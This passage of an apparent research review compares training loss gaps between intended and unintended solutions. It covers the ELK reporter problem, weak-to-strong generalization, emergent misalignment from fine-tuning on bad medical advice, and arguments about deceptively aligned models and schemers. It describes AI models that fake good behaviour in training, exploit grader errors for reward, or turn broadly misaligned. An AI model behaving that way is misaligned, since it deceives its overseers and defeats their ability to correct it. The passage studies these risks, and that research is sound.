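A lack of informative episodes may be a better explanation. To estimate a new policy's regret, the formula gives more weight to past episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. This works only if earlier policies sometimes produced such episodes. If the agent almost never reaches cheese outside the corner, its episodes provide very little evidence about a policy that would.

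### Shares, gaps and outcomes

The table lists the main results. Gaps are in nats per example for the supervised tasks and in units of reward for the others. The number of runs for Warstadt and colleagues includes those they later excluded because the model couldn't learn a feature by itself.

| Task | Share of distinguishing examples | Approximate gap | Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues: 1 million words of pretraining | 1% | 0.056 nats | Switch to grammar incomplete | 180 |
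| Same tasks, 10 or 100 million words | 0.3–1% | 0.020–0.056 nats | Grammar overtakes surface feature | 180 per share and amount of pretraining |
| Same tasks, 1 billion words | 0.1–0.3% | 0.008–0.020 nats | Grammar overtakes surface feature | 180 per share |
| Same tasks, about 30 billion words | 0% | 0 | Mixed | 60 |
| Lovering and colleagues: grammatical judgments | 0–50% | 0–0.48 nats | Share needed is smaller when the intended feature is easier to extract | 3 seeds per setting |
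| Shinoda and colleagues: question answering | 70–90% | Unknown | Equal scores for three of five shortcuts | 5 seeds per setting |
| Langosco and colleagues: CoinRun | 2% | At most 2% of the maximum reward | Intended goal learned | – |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues: cheese in the corner | About 10% | At most 0.1 | Ordinary training works | 8 seeds |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | At most 0.01 | Ordinary training works | – |
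| Cheese on a dish, longer training | 0.1% | At most 0.001 | Ordinary training gradually starts to work | 3 seeds |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Unknown | Ordinary training works | – |
| *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*: corner task without inner walls | 40–70% | 0.28–0.50 between second and third stages | Policies improve in stages, sometimes skipping the second | 14 or 15 seeds per setting |

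## Honest, deceptive and misaligned solutions in language models

In the maze and grammar tasks, researchers knew the right answer to every example that separated the two solutions. People supervising a very capable AI system may not know these answers, and some of their labels will then be wrong in the cases that matter most. Several arguments in AI safety concern this situation, where an honest solution and a deceptive one have equal or nearly equal training losses.

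### Honest answers and convincing answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. When a robber is about to put a fake screen in front of the camera, the predictor can forecast the footage only if its internal calculations reflect the tampering. The system's owners therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

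People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer with confidence. The intended solution, the direct translator, converts the predictor's calculations into human terms. Another solution, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would believe. As long as people judge the training cases correctly, both solutions give the same answers on them, so the loss gap is zero. If a robber later steals the diamond and fools the camera perfectly, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

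Wrong labels make the gap negative, as they did for the bird classifier. The human simulator reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, while the direct translator's answer to a mislabelled question doesn't match the label. If the footage fools people on 1% of the training questions, the gap is again −0.056 nats per question.

Christiano and colleagues consider how low the error rate would have to be. If 10,000 labels are enough to train the honest reporter, people can tolerate any rate well below 1 in 10,000. If they need a billion labels without a single error, the rate has to be about 1 in a billion. The gaps at these two rates are about −0.001 and −0.00000002 nats per label. But a single error still adds about 10 nats to the direct translator's total loss on the smaller dataset and 22 on the larger.

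The labels don't have to be perfect if training already favors the direct translator for another reason. Christiano and colleagues call the tolerable amount of error a margin of error, and the description-length rule can be used to estimate it. If the direct translator takes 5,000 fewer bits to describe than the human simulator, the rule favors it with up to about 390 wrong labels in a dataset of a million, or about 210 in a dataset of a billion. The result depends mostly on the number of errors, so a fixed error rate becomes more dangerous as the dataset grows.

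But the direct translator may be more complex than the human simulator. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's concepts, which may become harder as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern behind each object people recognize, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The rules people use to predict how those objects behave grow more slowly.

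A penalty on computation might favour honesty, because the direct translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. This works only if the training questions require reasoning that takes a lot of computation to simulate, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone could build such a dataset.

They also looked for ways to penalize suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose that after an action, tampering hides a theft from the camera 49% of the time, and the vault really stops the robber 1% of the time. People don't understand the action and think tampering is only 1% likely. When the footage shows the diamond, a human simulator treats the two explanations as equally likely. Overall, it reports tampering in 25% of cases, a successful defence in 25%, and both together in only 0.5%, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. The direct translator reports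 tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, without this negative correlation.

Penalizing the correlation would create a loss gap favouring honesty without any new labels, but a more elaborate dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describe a similar problem with rewarding reporters for more varied answers, since a human simulator can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers.

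All of these are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in every case they can imagine, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible failure. They don't estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a related question by putting a weak model in the place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. The share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

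(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap, while a student that imitates the supervisor perfectly also scores 60% and has recovered none of it.

Imitating the supervisor gives a much lower training loss than answering truthfully. If the labels were yes-or-no answers and 30% of them were wrong, a truthful student with calibrated confidence would have a loss 0.61 nats higher than a perfect imitator's. Burns and colleagues used probabilities as labels in the language tasks, which changes the size of this difference. Yet students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, they recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered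 more than half.

Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, but students closer in size to their supervisors could recover more than 40%. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

The loss gap favours imitation in every case, so it can't explain the successes. A better explanation is that the supervisor's mistakes were hard for the student to learn, while pretraining had made the right answers easy to extract. Burns and colleagues tested this by making imitation trivial. They added the supervisor's answer to every prompt and asked for the student's opinion. The labels didn't change, but the share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

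Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label, also mostly failed when the supervisor's answer was in the prompt. Average recovery was 4.6%, and it varied widely between tasks. On the original language benchmarks, the same term had raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

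In other experiments, Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong. When they flipped random labels, students often kept improving throughout training, because random errors have no pattern to learn. But students quickly learned the errors when the flipped labels were those of the longest prompts. In a simpler test, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features of a language model. If the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could copy it perfectly, the student did hardly any better than the supervisor.

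Students also copied more mistakes as training went on. The accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell on the preference task before they had seen all the data once, so they were learning a pattern in the errors and not just memorizing individual examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stronger weight decay didn't help significantly.

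Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data a student would imitate its supervisor perfectly. This expectation matches the upper data threshold that Marty and colleagues found with coloured digits. However, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes.

This result may not hold for human supervisors, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and so may find human mistakes much easier to predict than a small model's. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that, during pretraining, their students had seen examples of people performing the same tasks well. A system with abilities beyond any human's would have no such examples.

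Later work has tried to identify when students outperform their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) looks for a mechanism that does not require greater student capacity, stronger or different regularization, or early stopping, which are three common explanations. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that support the concern about overtraining, and finds that the supervisor also has to be well calibrated.

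According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits only the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. This fits the experiments with rearranged errors and implies that the supervisor's error rate alone can't predict whether a student will learn the truth.

Shortcuts can enter through both the supervisor and the data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies that case and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. The method in *Trust Functions* (2026) instead learns when to trust the supervisor's labels. The paper describes a persistent gap between students and models trained on correct labels, and notes that confident mistakes can destabilize a student's learning when the data change.

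### Bad medical advice or bad behaviour in general

Students in weak-to-strong experiments often learn something better than their labels, but fine-tuning can also teach a model something much worse than its training examples contain. In emergent misalignment, harmful examples from one narrow area make a language model behave badly in unrelated areas. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a model with 14 billion weights and trained small additions called adapters on only nine of its layers.

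The research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) compares two solutions to the same training data. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. A narrow solution, which gives bad medical advice and otherwise behaves normally, would fit the same examples, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce it.

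Soligo and colleagues obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty on any change in the model's predictions outside medicine, measured by KL divergence. They compared the solutions using three kinds of addition to one of the model's 48 layers: a fixed vector added to the internal state, a very restricted adapter and a less restricted one.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
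| Bad medical advice | About 60% of answers | Up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Best training loss on the medical examples | Lower | Higher |
| Size of the change to the model at its best loss | Smaller | Usually larger |
| Effect of random noise on the loss | Rises more slowly | Rises faster |
| Further training without the penalty | – | Returns to the general solution |

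For an experimenter who wants only bad medical advice, the narrow solution is the intended one, and the loss gap is negative. Soligo and colleagues measured the loss at many sizes of change, so the general solution's advantage doesn't come just from larger weights. The general solution is also more efficient in the sense used by Varma and colleagues, because it reaches a low loss with a smaller norm.

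A model that is bad at everything has a lower loss on medical questions than one that is bad only at medicine. One possible reason, suggested in the discussion below the post, is that the narrow solution has to determine whether each question is medical, while the general one doesn't. Suppose both solutions would give a particular bad answer 90% probability on a question identified as medical, and the narrow one would give it 10% otherwise. If the narrow solution assigns a 95% probability to the question being medical, it gives the answer 86% probability, and its loss is 0.045 nats higher than the general solution's. At 99.9%, the difference falls to 0.0009 nats.

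Another reader objected that language models can easily recognize medical questions. A third pointed out that the narrow solution came from training with an extra penalty, which usually raises the loss on the original data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that every narrow solution has a higher loss. The return to the general solution is better evidence, because both solutions then face the same objective. But loss, norm and stability all favour the general solution, so the experiment can't show which of them decides the outcome, or whether a smaller loss gap would have been enough.

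Adding good advice on other subjects gives the narrow solution an advantage, because those examples contradict a policy of giving bad advice everywhere. But this was surprisingly ineffective, and models still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. Soligo and colleagues had to reduce the bad advice to about a twelfth of the examples to eliminate general misalignment, and the models then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The good examples might not have covered the open-ended questions used to test for misalignment, so a model could have learned to give good advice on finance and still answer those questions badly.

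A model can also appear narrow when it is not. With a weaker penalty, some models at first gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but gave some once Soligo and colleagues scaled up the trained addition. The penalty had kept the general solution too weak to affect behaviour. Repeating only about 4 examples with the most restricted adapter, or 15 to 25 with the larger one, did produce narrow models. However, those models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

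The link between training loss and broad misalignment seems hard to break by changing the training schedule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports tests of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None produced better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises doubts about how stable the phenomenon is. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but the main cause was a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. A loss gap between two descriptions of a model's character may therefore depend partly on superficial features of the text, which makes it harder to say that the model has learned one character or the other.

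### Models that behave well for the wrong reasons

A deceptively aligned model has goals that its developers didn't intend, but behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so serves those goals. If it does this perfectly, its training loss and reward are the same as an honest model's. Arguments about how likely deceptive alignment is therefore depend on simplicity, speed and the order in which a model learns things.

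In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger admits that researchers understand the biases of machine learning poorly. In one of the two cases he considers, different training runs tend to reach the same kind of solution, so the finished solutions can be compared directly. He expects simplicity to favour deception in this case, because an honest model has to have the right goal built in, while a deceptive model can have almost any simple long-term goal and work out the desired behaviour from what it knows about training.

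This argument depends on the training loss gap being zero, or at least too small to outweigh the difference in complexity. A deceptive model may also save only a little complexity, because it still has to represent the training objective accurately to act on it.

If what a run learns early strongly affects the final model, Hubinger's argument concerns the path training takes. *Distillation of "How Likely is Deceptive Alignment?"* describes a model that understands its training but has a slightly wrong goal. In this account, a small change that makes the model care about the long term gives it a reason to perform well on everything, so its performance rises sharply. The argument assumes that each step towards deception brings a large advantage, even if the finished honest model would perform equally well. The experiments on learning order support the general idea that early solutions can block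 later ones, but the networks in them had no long-term plans.

Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming (his term for this kind of deception when the aim is to gain power) examines the same arguments in more detail. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023), he complains that discussions of simplicity are often too vague. He also separates two ways simplicity or speed could matter. They could help a model earn more reward, which would make them part of the performance gap, or training could prefer them even at equal reward.

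He suggests a way to estimate how many bits a schemer might save by having a simpler goal. A model that already has 2⁵⁰ concepts can refer to any of them with a 50-bit address, so choosing a simpler goal saves at most about 50 bits. Under the description-length rule, that is worth about 35 nats in total, which is 0.000035 nats per example over a million training examples, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token over a trillion tokens. The rule would favor an honest model with a larger loss advantage than this, even though it takes more bits to describe.

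Schemers could well have such a disadvantage. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, including deciding to cooperate with training. If this used up capacity and raised the loss by 0.0001 nats per example, it would cancel a 50-bit advantage in simplicity after about 350,000 examples. No experiment in this literature has measured that increase in loss, and it could be close to zero for a model that reasons about its situation anyway. The calculation also assumes that training weighs loss against complexity like an ideal learner, which real networks do only approximately. Carlsmith treats the path of training separately, since a model might become a schemer before this comparison matters.

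Simplicity arguments are closely related to counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes their basic form, in which one should expect an X if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to deception, the argument is that many goals would lead a model to scheme, while only a few would make it honest. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version, which assumes that the possible goals are equally likely, from a hazy one, which assumes only that there are enough ways to become a schemer to take the possibility seriously.

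Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A similar count would predict that neural networks always overfit, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed on it, but networks often generalize well. One reply is that networks generalize partly because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent overfitting, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming.

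Measurements support Belrose and Pope against the strict version of the counting argument, which treats all goals or functions as equally likely. In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, a tiny fraction of the possible patterns of answers accounted for nearly all the trained networks, which the strict version would not predict. Counting the weight settings that produce each function fits the data much better, but that is essentially a simplicity argument, and nobody knows how to apply it to goals. The result therefore removes one reason to expect schemers but does not show that they are unlikely.

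Quintin Pope discussed this difficulty in a review of 16 papers on the biases of gradient descent. Researchers can rank simple mathematical functions by how easily a network learns them, but they can't yet use such rankings to predict a tendency towards deception. Pope also repeated one of the tests by Shah and colleagues in which networks used an imperfect simple feature and memorized its exceptions. Even after 2.5 million steps with weight decay, the networks hadn't switched to the more complex feature that classified every example correctly. But we can't use this test to determine which of two goals is simpler.

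In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start from behaviour instead of complexity. They treat reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens the patterns of thought behind rewarded behaviour. A model that wants reward, a schemer, and a model with a mixture of useful drives can all earn high reward. If they behave identically in training, the reward gap between them is zero and selection can't separate them, so the outcome depends on which motivations training tends to produce in the first place.

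Errors in the reward break this tie, much as label errors do for the human simulator. Suppose graders give one unit of undeserved reward to a convincing but false answer in 0.1% of episodes. A reward-seeking model that exploits every such error receives an average of 0.001 more reward per episode than an honest one. If a single adjustable score controls the probability that the model acts on the reward-seeking motivation, as in the earlier example of an agent choosing its target, plain gradient ascent takes about 108,000 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) to raise that probability from 1% to 50%. Halving the gap doubles the time. In this idealized model, even a steady advantage this small would eventually decide the outcome, but an ordinary training run might end long before then. In the corner mazes, reward gaps of up to 0.01 were too small for ordinary training to change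 the agent's goal.

In the mazes, researchers can tell two goals apart by moving the cheese. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that in a capable model, different motives can produce very similar behaviour in training but completely different actions later. This follow-up also notes that the original account omits an important possibility, which is that a model may change its motivations by reflecting on them. Selection by reward would then determine the model's initial motivations, and its later reasoning could lead it to others that no training loss had compared.
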